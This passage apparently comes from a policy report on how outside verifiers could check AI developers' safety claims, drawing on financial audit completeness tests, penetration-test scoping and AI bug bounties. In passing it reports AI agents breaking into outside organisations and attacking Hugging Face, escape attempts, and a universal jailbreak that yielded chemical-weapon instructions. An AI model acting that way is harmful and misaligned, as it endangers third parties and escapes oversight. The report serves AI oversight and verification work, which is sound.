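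METR's reviews of a different section, on automated research, show what more evidence can add. For the February edition of the report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before automating it completely. A careful reader could have spotted this omission from the document alone, because it was in the argument itself. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants and an internal review of the report.

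METR got much more for the August edition. Its list, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November.

| METR's review | Section | Main evidence | METR's view |
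|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research (February report) | The report plus selected internal documents | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish it and its argument missed a possibility |
| October 2026 | Misalignment (August report) | The internal report only | Risk low, methodology open to question |
| November 2026 | Automated research (August report) | Private report, extensive internal data, interviews | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

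METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, even when it had more access. In November, the additional access let METR disagree about whether a warning threshold had been crossed, which would have been hard to judge from a document in which Anthropic had already interpreted the data. The comparison is imperfect because the sections and questions differ. Even in November, the interviews' predefined scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

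### Sound processes and tidy records

A developer can search widely, consult good people, record everything and still miss a danger, because its experts share the assumptions of their field. It can also exclude a danger by following its own rules. If a verifier had been asked only whether OpenAI applied its published criteria when it removed persuasion from its list of risks, the answer would probably have been yes, but OpenAI's critics objected to the criteria themselves. Verifiers therefore need to check the criteria as well as how the company applied them, and they need some outside standard to judge the criteria against.

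Companies also learn what verifiers look for. Once a developer knows that a verifier will ask for a long list of rejected threats, its staff can write one in an afternoon, with a sensible reason for each entry. If careless developers learn to produce good paperwork, so that 80% of them pass instead of 30%, a pass lowers the estimate of the reader who started at 2.6% only to about 2.5%, because nearly every developer passes.

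Even honest developers may write fewer memos like "we considered this and ran out of time." Such a memo is exactly what a verifier needs, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it against the developer after an accident.

The best protection is to examine records that nobody wrote for the checker, such as old drafts, internal messages and raw logs. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three break-ins at outside organisations. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff came by chance across a set that the scan had missed, containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

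## How financial auditors look for what is missing

Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in by chance. Financial auditors look for omissions deliberately, because a company can appear healthier than it is by leaving debts out of its accounts.

When managers publish accounts, they make several claims, most of them implicit. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, sorts these claims into five kinds. Existence means that the assets and debts in the accounts are real, and completeness means that the accounts include every transaction and balance they should. The other three concern value, ownership and presentation. PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, guidance from 1986 that has since been withdrawn, explains that auditors test the other four claims by examining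 what is in the accounts, but to test completeness they have to consider what someone may have left out.

### Testing in two directions

To check that a recorded debt exists, an auditor picks an entry in the ledger (the company's master record of transactions) and looks for the invoice that supports it. To check whether a debt is missing, the auditor starts with an invoice, a delivery note or a letter from a bank, and looks for a matching entry in the ledger. PCAOB's *AU Section 326*, an older American standard, describes both methods.

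When auditors look for missing items, what they test matters more than how much they test. The British standard on audit evidence, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2025), gives the example of payables, the sums a company owes its suppliers. Testing the recorded payables can reveal that the total is too high, but is not relevant to whether it is too low.

*Audit Monitoring Review*, in which the accountancy body ACCA lists common faults, describes auditors who see a small balance, conclude that the risk is low, and never ask what is missing from the balance.

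### The procedures

The best-known way to search for missing debts is to check payments made after the year-end. If a company's year ends on 31 December, the auditor takes payments from January and February and finds the invoice or delivery record for each one. A January payment for goods that arrived in December means that the company owed the money at the year-end, so the debt should be in the December accounts. This works because suppliers want their money and a company can't easily leave a bill unpaid for long, even if it keeps the bill out of its ledger. McGraw Hill's *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a textbook chapter, adds that auditors can ask managers how they catch late bills, and go through orders, delivery records and invoices that nobody has matched to each other.

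Auditors can also write to suppliers and ask what the company owes them. McGraw Hill includes suppliers with small or zero recorded balances as well as those with the largest, because a supplier whose invoices have gone missing will have a small balance or none.

For any such request, PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) requires the auditor to correspond directly with the outside party, so that the company can't alter the request or the reply. A blank form, on which the supplier fills in the amount, may give better evidence than one with the company's figure already printed on it, though fewer suppliers may reply. If a supplier doesn't answer, the auditor follows up and then looks for other evidence.

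Bank confirmations can reveal debts that a check of later payments would miss. A company that guarantees someone else's loan promises to repay it if the borrower doesn't, but pays nothing when it signs. The bank will have a record of the promise. Under AS 2310, auditors should consider asking a bank about credit lines, other debts and guarantees as well as the cash in the account. How much they ask depends on the risk they see. They also have to know which banks to ask, and a company hiding a loan is unlikely to name the lender.

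Cut-off tests deal with transactions close to the year-end. The auditor takes the last delivery records of December and the first of January and checks that each was recorded in the right year. If the company numbers its delivery records in sequence, a gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing.

In analytical comparison, the auditor checks figures that should move together against each other. Suppose a company paid 48 million in interest when lenders were charging about 6%. That implies average borrowing of about 800 million. If the accounts show 500 million, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 300 million. Managers can defeat this test by hiding the interest along with the loan.

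Auditors search for **related parties**, which are people and businesses with close ties to the company, such as the founder's other firms. Dealings with them can move money out of the company or put debts into it for someone else's benefit. Managers supply a list, and auditors check board minutes, share registers and unusual transactions for names missing from it. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces a 2010 standard that lists matters where the limits of an audit are particularly significant, including whether all related-party relationships are accounted for.

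Finally, managers sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have recorded every transaction. Under the 1986 guidance, this statement can't establish completeness, even together with the auditor's view of the company's controls. The letter is useful mainly because managers who sign it after deliberately omitting a transaction have lied in writing.

### A worked projection

Suppose a company pays out 20 million in the two months after its year-end. The auditor examines 4 million of these payments and finds 240,000 for goods and services that the company received before the year-end but left out of that year's accounts. The auditor has set the materiality limit at 1 million.

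240,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 6%

6% × 20,000,000 = 1,200,000

The auditor has proof of only 240,000, well within the limit, but the estimate for all the payments is above it.

Before relying on that estimate, the auditor has to consider how the 4 million was selected. AS 1105 allows auditors to test the largest or most suspicious items, but they can't project the results to everything else. McGraw Hill's procedure starts with large payments, so an auditor following it could wrongly project the results in this way. If the 4 million consisted of the largest payments, the auditor knows that 240,000 is missing but very little about the other 16 million. The auditor would then take a representative sample of that 16 million. If the sample showed a rate of 3%, the estimate would be 240,000 + 480,000 = 720,000, which is below the limit.

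If the 4 million was a representative sample, the estimate of 1.2 million stands, and the auditor looks for the cause. If, for example, one warehouse sent in its December invoices late, the auditor can examine everything from that warehouse but must still test enough of the other payments to show that the problem is limited to it. If somebody held invoices back to make the year's profit look better, the auditor has found a possible fraud and must reconsider the rest of the audit.

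Managers may offer to add only the 240,000 to the accounts, which would bring the estimate of what is still missing to 960,000, just under the limit. An auditor who accepted would be treating that estimate as a fact, when the true amount could be over the limit. If the auditor had drawn a random sample of 400 from 2,000 payments of 10,000 each, the usual 95% range for the amount still missing would run from about 0.5 million to 1.4 million. Errors elsewhere in the accounts also count towards the limit.

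A better option is for the company to check the remaining 16 million itself and record whatever it finds. The auditor then tests that work. The auditor could also examine more payments until the range is narrow enough to support a conclusion. If the company corrects its accounts, readers will probably never hear about the problem. If it refuses and the error is material, the auditor gives a qualified or adverse opinion.

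This covers only debts the company paid within two months. A five-year loan with no repayment due until the end would not be among the 20 million.

### Duties, limits and legal rights

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the board that also wrote ISAE 3000, covers fraud and applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Managers and the board of directors are primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor must plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error.

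The IAASB accepts that a properly conducted audit will sometimes miss a material misstatement. The risk is higher for fraud than for honest mistakes, and higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can change the records and override controls that would stop other employees. The FRC lists deliberate failure to record transactions as an example of concealment, along with forgery and lying to the auditor. It adds that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. For instance, a supplier who is part of the fraud will confirm whatever balance the company wants. The IAASB does not let auditors use these limits to justify settling for weak evidence.

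Britain's *Companies Act 2006* gives auditors a right of access at all times to a company's books and accounts. *Directors duties*, a guide from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that auditors can also require officers and employees to provide any information the auditors think necessary, except legally privileged material.

By law, an auditor who fails to obtain all the information necessary for the audit must say so in the report. OpenAI's assessors, by contrast, have only the rights that their agreements give them.

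These powers are weaker in practice than they look. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a British auditor misleading information commits an offence, but ICAEW's *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion piece, argues that successful prosecutions are practically non-existent. Managers already hiding billions may not be deterred by another offence. The duty to report missing information also depends on auditors being willing to report a client who pays them.

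### NMC Health and Parmalat

NMC Health, a private hospital operator based in the United Arab Emirates, joined the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies, in 2017. EY, one of the four biggest accounting firms, audited its accounts for 2012 to 2018 and expressed no reservations about them. In December 2019 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, questioned NMC's finances, and the shares lost almost a third of their value in a day. NMC then disclosed more than $4 billion of hidden debt and collapsed in 2020.

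NMC Health's administrators (the insolvency specialists who took it over) sued EY for £1.94 billion plus interest, largely over undisclosed guarantees, according to The National's *NMC Health withdraws £2bn UK lawsuit against EY* (2026). *NMC Health v EY* (Bubb Humfryes, 2026), a review for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, describes the administrators' allegation that senior managers in effect kept two sets of books to inflate the company's performance and conceal dealings with related parties that enriched insiders. The administrators also alleged that large undisclosed loans, often guaranteed by the parent company, paid for those dealings.

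If that is right, the fraud combined the kinds of omission that auditors find hardest to detect. Checking supplier payments would have done little to reveal a guarantee. A bank could have disclosed one if the auditors had known which bank to ask and it had answered honestly.

The administrators argued that EY missed much more basic signs. They accused it of failing to scrutinise NMC's general ledger and of overlooking red flags, according to Accountancy Age's *EY faces £2bn lawsuit over “extremely serious” audit failings at NMC Health* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EY Accused of Negligence at £2 Billion Trial Over NMC Health* (2025) reports that their lawyers also argued that EY continued the audit despite suspecting that managers were withholding key documents. The duty to report missing information exists for this situation. EY replied that NMC's senior staff had committed the fraud and hidden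 it from the auditors.

The Financial Reporting Council had been looking into the same work. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY's NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025) quotes the council's provisional finding that EY showed "a complete lack of professional skepticism" in the 2018 audit. NMC's lawyers chose which parts of the early report to quote.

No judge ruled on whether EY was negligent. The trial ended in October 2025, but NMC withdrew its claim in January 2026, before the judgment, under a settlement in which EY admitted no liability. NDTV Profit's *EY Pays Over 100 Million Pounds to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* reports that a filing by the administrators in May showed £105.5 million from settled legal claims, and that people familiar with the matter said this was EY's payment. The amount is about 5% of what the administrators wanted. Bubb Humfryes considers the settlement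 a solid result for EY and a sign that its arguments had serious merit.

He may be right, but some of those arguments had little to do with whether EY should have found the debt. If the people in charge of NMC were themselves part of the fraud, for example, it isn't clear what a warning to them would have achieved. The settlement also did not resolve how sophisticated a fraud has to be before an auditor is not liable for missing it.

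In November 2026 a court in Abu Dhabi found NMC's founder, BR Shetty, and its former chief executive, Prasanth Manghat, liable for fraudulent trading (Thyagarajan, 2026, *NMC founder BR Shetty held liable for $5.4 billion healthcare fraud*). Shetty had knowingly taken part in an eight-year fraud, according to Paul (2026, *Abu Dhabi court finds NMC Health founder Dr BR Shetty liable*). The court has yet to decide how much each man must pay, with $5.397 billion as the starting point (EconoTimes, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Court Finds NMC Leaders Liable for Fraudulent and Wrongful Trading*). The ruling supports EY's account of who committed the fraud, but it doesn't settle whether a more sceptical auditor would have caught them.

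Parmalat, an Italian food group that collapsed in December 2003, is an older example of a failed confirmation. Its auditors asked Bank of America to confirm that a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands held about €3.95 billion at the bank, and a letter on the bank's letterhead confirmed it. The letter was forged and the account did not exist. Since net debt is debt minus cash, the nonexistent cash made the group's net debt look much smaller. Accountants who later went through the books put net debt at €14.3 billion, nearly eight times the figure Parmalat had reported. The auditors had reportedly sent the request through Parmalat's own mail, which the rule on direct contact now forbids.

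We can't judge from two famous failures how often these searches succeed, because when an auditor finds a missing debt and the company adds it to the accounts, nobody outside hears of it. But the failures do show that outside evidence protects readers only if the auditor contacts the right outsider directly and insists on an answer.

### What AI testing could borrow

Financial auditors have a rulebook from outside the company, books in which every transaction appears twice, and other businesses that hold matching records.

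Accounting standards set out what a company must disclose, so an auditor who finds an undisclosed guarantee can point to the standard that requires its disclosure. An AI verifier who notices an untested danger can often say only that a sensible developer would have tested it. The four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice are a start, and experts could write a longer list. They would need to revise it often, because new models gain new abilities, whereas loans change little from year to year.

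Double entry is harder to copy, and it catches only some omissions. When a company borrows 10 million, its books show 10 million more cash and 10 million more debt. If somebody leaves out only the debt, the books won't balance because nothing explains the extra cash. But if somebody leaves out both a supplier's bill and the matching expense, the books still balance, and only outside evidence will reveal the omission.

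The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, because every hour that a chip works goes to some job. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should see, among other things, records of how a company allocates its computing power. Suppose a developer's data centres supplied 100 million chip-hours in a quarter and its job logs account for 93 million. A verifier could ask what happened to the other 7 million, and might discover a training run or a whole model that the safety report never mentions. But a single test for a dangerous capability might use only 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.005% of the total, and nobody would notice if it were missing. Nor would these records reveal that the developer had never run a test, because a test that isn't run uses no computing power.

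Numbering every test would be an easier way to catch unreported ones. If the developer's systems numbered each evaluation before it started, and staff couldn't delete the record, a verifier who saw a report jump from test 417 to 419 could ask for the results of 418. The 1986 guidance describes a similar problem in casinos, which take much of their revenue in cash. Auditors may struggle to find unrecorded cash afterwards, so they have to rely partly on the casino's controls over recording it. AI tests that only employees see may be just as hard to find later, so a verifier would have to check, while the tests are running, that the numbering works and that nobody can switch it off.

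Some matching records do already exist outside AI companies.

| Record | Who holds it | Omission it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bills and job logs | Cloud or data-centre firms, and the developer | A training run or model missing from the report | Small tests, and tests nobody ran |
| Outside testers' files | Contractors and research groups | A finding the developer left out | Tests that only employees ran |
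| Incident reports | The developer, and any organisation the incident harmed | A kind of harm that no category covers | Harm that nobody has noticed, or that hasn't happened yet |
| User data | The developer | Uses that nobody planned for | Models without outside users |

Outside testers are the closest match to suppliers. A verifier could write to every group the developer has worked with and ask what they tested and what they found. This would include any groups the safety report doesn't mention, which are the equivalent of suppliers with zero balances. Many testers will have signed confidentiality agreements, so the developer would need to release them to answer. Auditors need similar permission from a client when they write to its bank.

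Incident reports resemble payments after the year-end, because they reveal something that was already true when the developer wrote its report. A verifier could also use a sample of them to estimate how many involve risks the developer didn't list. If a random sample of 500 from 5,000 incident reports contained 30 that fit none of the listed risks, the 6% rate would project to about 300 overall. That would be good evidence that the list is too short, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the missing risks are. An auditor can add up missing debts in money, but one of the 300 incidents might matter more than all the others combined.

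The verifier would also have to check that no reports are missing from the 5,000. AS 1105 requires auditors who rely on information from the company to test whether it is complete, or to test the company's controls over its completeness. The same rule would make sense for AI, because Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts missed a break-in. Organisations whose systems were broken into may have their own logs, which would give a verifier a second way to find break-ins.

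User data is the most sensitive of these records. Verifiers could study a sample with names removed, or they could have the developer's systems sort conversations by topic and then check a few hundred of the results themselves. This might show that many people were asking a model for a kind of help that nobody had thought to test. But the developer controls the data, which makes it less trustworthy than a letter from a bank, and there is no data until people start using the model.

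Even with all these records, an AI verifier would be at an important disadvantage to a financial auditor, because some AI dangers may give no early sign. A supplier whose bill goes unpaid will usually complain within weeks. An agent that tries to break out of its enclosure may also be noticed early, since it may try many times before it causes a disaster, and each attempt can leave a log. But a model that could help someone make a new biological weapon might give no sign until somebody used it.

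Brundage and colleagues hope that auditors will eventually be able to rule out material deception by an AI company. They reserve this for the highest of their assurance levels and acknowledge that it isn't yet feasible. Financial auditors don't promise to rule out material deception, even though they have legal powers and can draw on outside records.

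## Scope set by the client in penetration tests and bug bounties

British auditors have a legal right to see a company's books, but specialists who test a company's computer security need its permission, because breaking into a computer without the owner's consent is a crime. The client therefore decides what they may test, much as an AI developer decides which dangers to test for. Security testing has worked this way for decades, and regulators and others have found some ways to limit the client's choice.

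In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its systems as a criminal would and report how far they got. The contract lists the systems, the dates and the permitted methods. In a bug bounty, which is open to many more people, the company publishes rules and rewards outsiders who report flaws within them. Unlike penetration testers, who earn the same fee whatever they find, bounty hunters are paid only for flaws the rules cover, so they have little reason to look at anything else.

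### Writing the scope

The scope document for a hospital's penetration test might include these (invented) clauses:

> The scope covers the public website, the appointment system and staff email. Testing runs from 3 to 14 May, between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. Systems connected to patient monitors, the contractor-run payroll service and any system not named above are out of scope. Testers who find a way into an excluded system will stop, record it and phone the security manager.

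The hospital has a decent reason for each exclusion. A test that crashed a patient monitor could kill someone. The payroll computers belong to the contractor, so the hospital can't give permission to attack them. Excluding "any system not named above" saves money. If the hospital has 400 systems and testing one thoroughly takes two days, testing them all would take one person 800 working days, or more than three years. But that exclusion also covers every system the hospital has forgotten it owns.

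A bounty's scope can be much wider. In early 2025 the rules of Google's main programme, which has run since 2010, covered in principle any web service owned by Google or its sister companies that handled reasonably sensitive user data. Under such a rule, a new service is in scope from its first day without anyone adding it to a list. Google did not authorise tests of applications that its cloud customers run on its computers, though the customers could. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded third-party websites.

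Testers take these limits seriously because their work would be a crime without permission, and clients are sometimes wrong about what they can permit. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two penetration testers inside a county courthouse at night. The state's judicial branch had hired their firm, Coalfire, but the county owned the building and disputed the state's right to let anyone break in. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later.

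Criminals break in through whichever system they can. In October 2015 an attacker took the personal data of 156,959 customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, including bank account details in 15,656 cases. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the attacker got in through old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired with Tiscali's British business in 2009. TalkTalk did not know that the pages existed or that they led to a customer database. The regulator fined it £400,000.

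Testers who had tested every system on TalkTalk's list would have missed those pages, and could still have written an accurate and favourable report.

### Payment-card rules

Any business that handles card payments has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, written by a council that the big card networks founded. The standard defines its own scope, which includes every system that stores, processes or transmits card data and every system that could affect the security of those. A business can take a computer out of scope by isolating it from the card systems, but must then have someone test the isolation at least once a year.

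The shop must also confirm its scope every year, and after any significant change, by tracing where card data goes. Companies that handle card data for others must do this every six months. The yearly penetration tests must cover the whole boundary of the card systems and the critical systems inside, so the client can't exclude a server that holds card numbers because the results might be embarrassing.

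Still, the standard protects only card data. A forgotten database of names, addresses and bank account numbers is outside it.

AI developers couldn't copy the tracing of card numbers, because software can search a network for a standard number format, but no similar search will find a dangerous ability inside a model. The rule about isolated systems would transfer better. A standard could put every highly capable model in scope, including unreleased ones, unless the developer had isolated it and an outsider had tested the isolation. Such a test might have exposed the weak isolation before the Hugging Face attack.

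### Supervisors who validate the scope

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, brings a public authority into the decision. Authorities select the institutions that must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least every three years. It works roughly like this:

1. The bank lists its critical or important functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them, including systems that outside suppliers run.
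2. It proposes which functions the test should cover. The law requires several or all of them.
3. The supervisor validates the scope.
4. Specialists research who is likely to attack this particular bank, and how.
5. Testers use that research to attack the live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a few of the bank's staff know about it.
6. The authority issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements. It doesn't certify that the bank is secure.

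A bank that left payments out of its proposed scope would have to persuade its supervisor, which also sees what other banks propose. This review limits the bank's control over the scope, but the bank still writes the first draft, and a test that covers "several" functions can leave quite a few untested.

Something similar could work for AI. A developer would propose the harms it plans to test for, and a regulator would have to agree before the tests began. The regulator would have less to go on, because a bank can list its functions far more completely than anyone can list the ways an AI model might cause harm. (A power to order further tests afterwards is a separate matter.)

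### Channels that accept anything

An organisation can also let people report a flaw in any of its systems, usually without offering a reward. In September 2020 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a policy allowing this. Each policy had to promise that the agency would not take legal action against researchers who tried in good faith to follow it. Within two years, it also had to cover every agency system that people could reach from the internet. Covering every such system deals with the TalkTalk problem better than the other two approaches, because it includes forgotten web pages that nobody would know to list.

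Open channels attract bad reports as well as good ones, and AI has made this much worse. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, explains a freeze in one of Google's bounties. Technology companies complain that a flood of poorly researched reports written with AI makes real flaws harder to find. In a hypothetical example, a company that receives 1,000 reports a month, takes half an hour to check each one and finds 20 useful would spend 25 hours of staff time per useful report. A developer that opened a channel for any AI danger would have to pay people to read the reports.

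### What AI developers pay outsiders to find

Bounties for ordinary software flaws are well established at AI companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports an increase in November. The rules for harmful behaviour by the model itself, by contrast, mostly concern jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful questions.

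In March OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that aren't security flaws, and in July OpenAI (2026) made a private bounty on biological risks permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers similar problems. Google launched its AI programme in October 2025, as Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the top reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both test models, make the widest comparison in their opinion piece *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

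| Programme | Accepts | Leaves out | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in its software | Harmful model behaviour | Up to $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful acts by agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; rule-breaking text with no demonstrable impact | Public; other flaws considered case by case |
| OpenAI, biological | Universal jailbreaks that pass a preset challenge on GPT-5.6 | Everything else | $50,000; by application, with a confidentiality agreement |
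| Anthropic, biological | Universal jailbreaks that answer questions Anthropic supplies | Everything else | Up to $35,000; by application, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for hacking | Other harms | Unpaid; open to anyone, no confidentiality agreement |
| Google, AI | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse in AI products | Jailbreaks and alignment problems | Up to $30,000 |

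In the biological programmes, the company chooses the target and leaves the method to outsiders. The first version of OpenAI's bounty, in July 2025, covered one product and ten preset questions about biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). The version from the following spring, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), again covered one product, with five questions on biology. An entrant might show that the safeguards around those questions are weak, but cannot win by showing that the model is dangerous in some other way.

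OpenAI's safety bounty is more open. It accepts a report of any potentially harmful agent action, even one not on its list, if the report shows plausible and material harm. The bounty could therefore cover dangers OpenAI never thought of. But bounty hunters can use only the products OpenAI gives them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's research systems.

If someone found that a chatbot would readily plan a propaganda campaign before an election, the flaw would fall outside Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes, which cover biology and hacking. OpenAI might consider the report case by case, but only if the flaw gives a direct path to harming users and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A danger with no obvious fix would not meet the second condition. Similarly, a danger can't become one of OpenAI's tracked risks if there is no good test for it.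 Google tests its own models for harmful manipulation, but its bounty programme sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with content, although the company still encourages people to report them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also thinks such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. A bounty does suit faults that one engineer can fix in an afternoon better than a general tendency to give bad advice. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that jailbreaks take so long to fix. They also tried the reporting buttons inside Google's product and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, and they received no acknowledgement when they complained about an answer.

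Payouts also influence what researchers test. OpenAI's top payout for a software flaw is more than three times its reward for a universal biological jailbreak. However, Help Net Security reports that the top amounts are for exceptional findings, and that an ordinary critical flaw earns up to $30,000 before bonuses.

The company that sets the scope usually also judges the submissions. Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information, and participants can't disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this protects the companies' reputations more than the public. Both have a stake, since Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. But Anthropic's cyber channel suggests that such secrecy isn't always necessary.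 Researchers there can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the US government reportedly got access to Fable 5 suspended over a cyber jailbreak.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

An outsider who wants to test for a danger that no bounty covers may be breaking the company's terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. In March 2025 Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues made a fuller proposal in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. More than 30 researchers were behind it, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous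 AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a standard report form, with rules of good conduct such as doing no harm to users and respecting their privacy
- "safe harbours", in which companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports between companies and track what each did about them

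The third part matters because a flaw in one company's model often appears in others.

Legal protection for researchers has improved somewhat. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main American hacking law. Ilona Cohen, legal chief of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, thinks the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard AI safe harbour that its clients can adopt. Those that do promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests of a model's behaviour, and to support researchers if a third party sues. They can't withdraw the protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith.

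HackerOne says that adopting the safe harbour does not change a programme's scope. A researcher who tests a chatbot for manipulation might therefore be safe from a lawsuit, but the company could still reject the report.

Adoption by the leading developers is hard to judge. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's old disclosure programme (Anthropic, 2026) marks the standard security safe harbour as adopted and leaves the entry for the AI safe harbour blank. A public bounty had replaced that programme by May, and its terms may differ. Brundage and colleagues point out that, without waiting for legislation, developers could publish permission to test, open channels for reporting a wide range of harms and promise not to retaliate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests legal protection within the agreed scope for assessors working inside a company, which gives them good reason not to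 go outside it.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a standard form for reporting AI flaws. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The four company channels they examined each accepted only one kind of report, either vulnerabilities or safety incidents, while public databases such as the AI Incident Database accepted much more. The new form accepts any flaw, has only six required questions, and is meant to send each report to every company and public body it concerns.

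Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released their form for reporting AI flaws on 1 July, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for an independent clearing house and saw the form as a first step towards one.

Even a working form would be useful only if someone read the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, including redacted proof that the model had given instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of liability may be part of the reason companies don't respond to such reports.

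## Should verifiers have a right to add tests?

Barton-Cooper's email did not oblige xAI to reply or test anything. A verifier with a contract can do better, because it can agree with the developer in advance what happens when it thinks a test is missing. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, argues that outside evaluators have legitimacy partly because they have no conflict of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for". That advantage is lost if the developer chooses the risks.

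### From asking for a test to requiring one

A right to add tests could range from permission to suggest them to a veto over a model's release. Suppose the hypothetical developer has never tested whether its model could run a propaganda campaign, and the verifier wants to know.

| The verifier's right | What it can do about the missing test | How the developer can still avoid the test |
|---|---|---|
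| To ask | Request it | Say no, or never answer |
| To have refusals published | List the request and the refusal in a public report | Refuse and put up with the embarrassment |
| To receive a reasoned answer | Read the developer's grounds and dispute them | Find a plausible reason |
| To spend a reserved budget | Run the test with time and computing power set aside in advance | Agree only to a very small budget |
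| To withhold a conclusion | Give no opinion until someone runs the test | Do without the opinion, or hire another verifier |
| To require a test | Order it and make the release wait | End the contract |

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment to OpenAI, but it could only ask, and it got an assessment of one training run. Publishing refusals, as Transluce plans to do, makes it harder for developers to refuse. If a developer also explains its refusal, other people can check the reasons. For example, a specialist can dispute a claim that no valid test for propaganda exists.

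A verifier with a reserved budget can test whatever it thinks matters without having to persuade anyone. The developer might, for example, set aside 20 working days of access and a fixed amount of computing power. METR and Redwood Research didn't have this freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not query the model involved, so they could study what the agents had done but couldn't test what else the agents might do.

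A verifier's power to withhold a conclusion depends on how much someone else needs that conclusion. If an insurer won't cover the model without one, the developer will probably run the test the verifier wants. If nobody requires one, the developer can publish its own results or look for a more accommodating verifier. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, but those terms would work only if they bound nearly every auditor.

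Even a contractual right to require a test lasts only as long as the contract, so a right that the developer can't opt out of has to come from law.

### Which choices the proposals would give to verifiers

Most published proposals would give verifiers a lot of freedom over how to test and what to read, but less say over which dangers to test for.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts "open-ended" assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods, and acknowledges that these can reveal risks "invisible to internal evaluation frameworks". This is the main argument for letting outsiders add tests. But the Forum describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer decides whether an open-ended assessment happens.

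Brundage and colleagues go furthest. They want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

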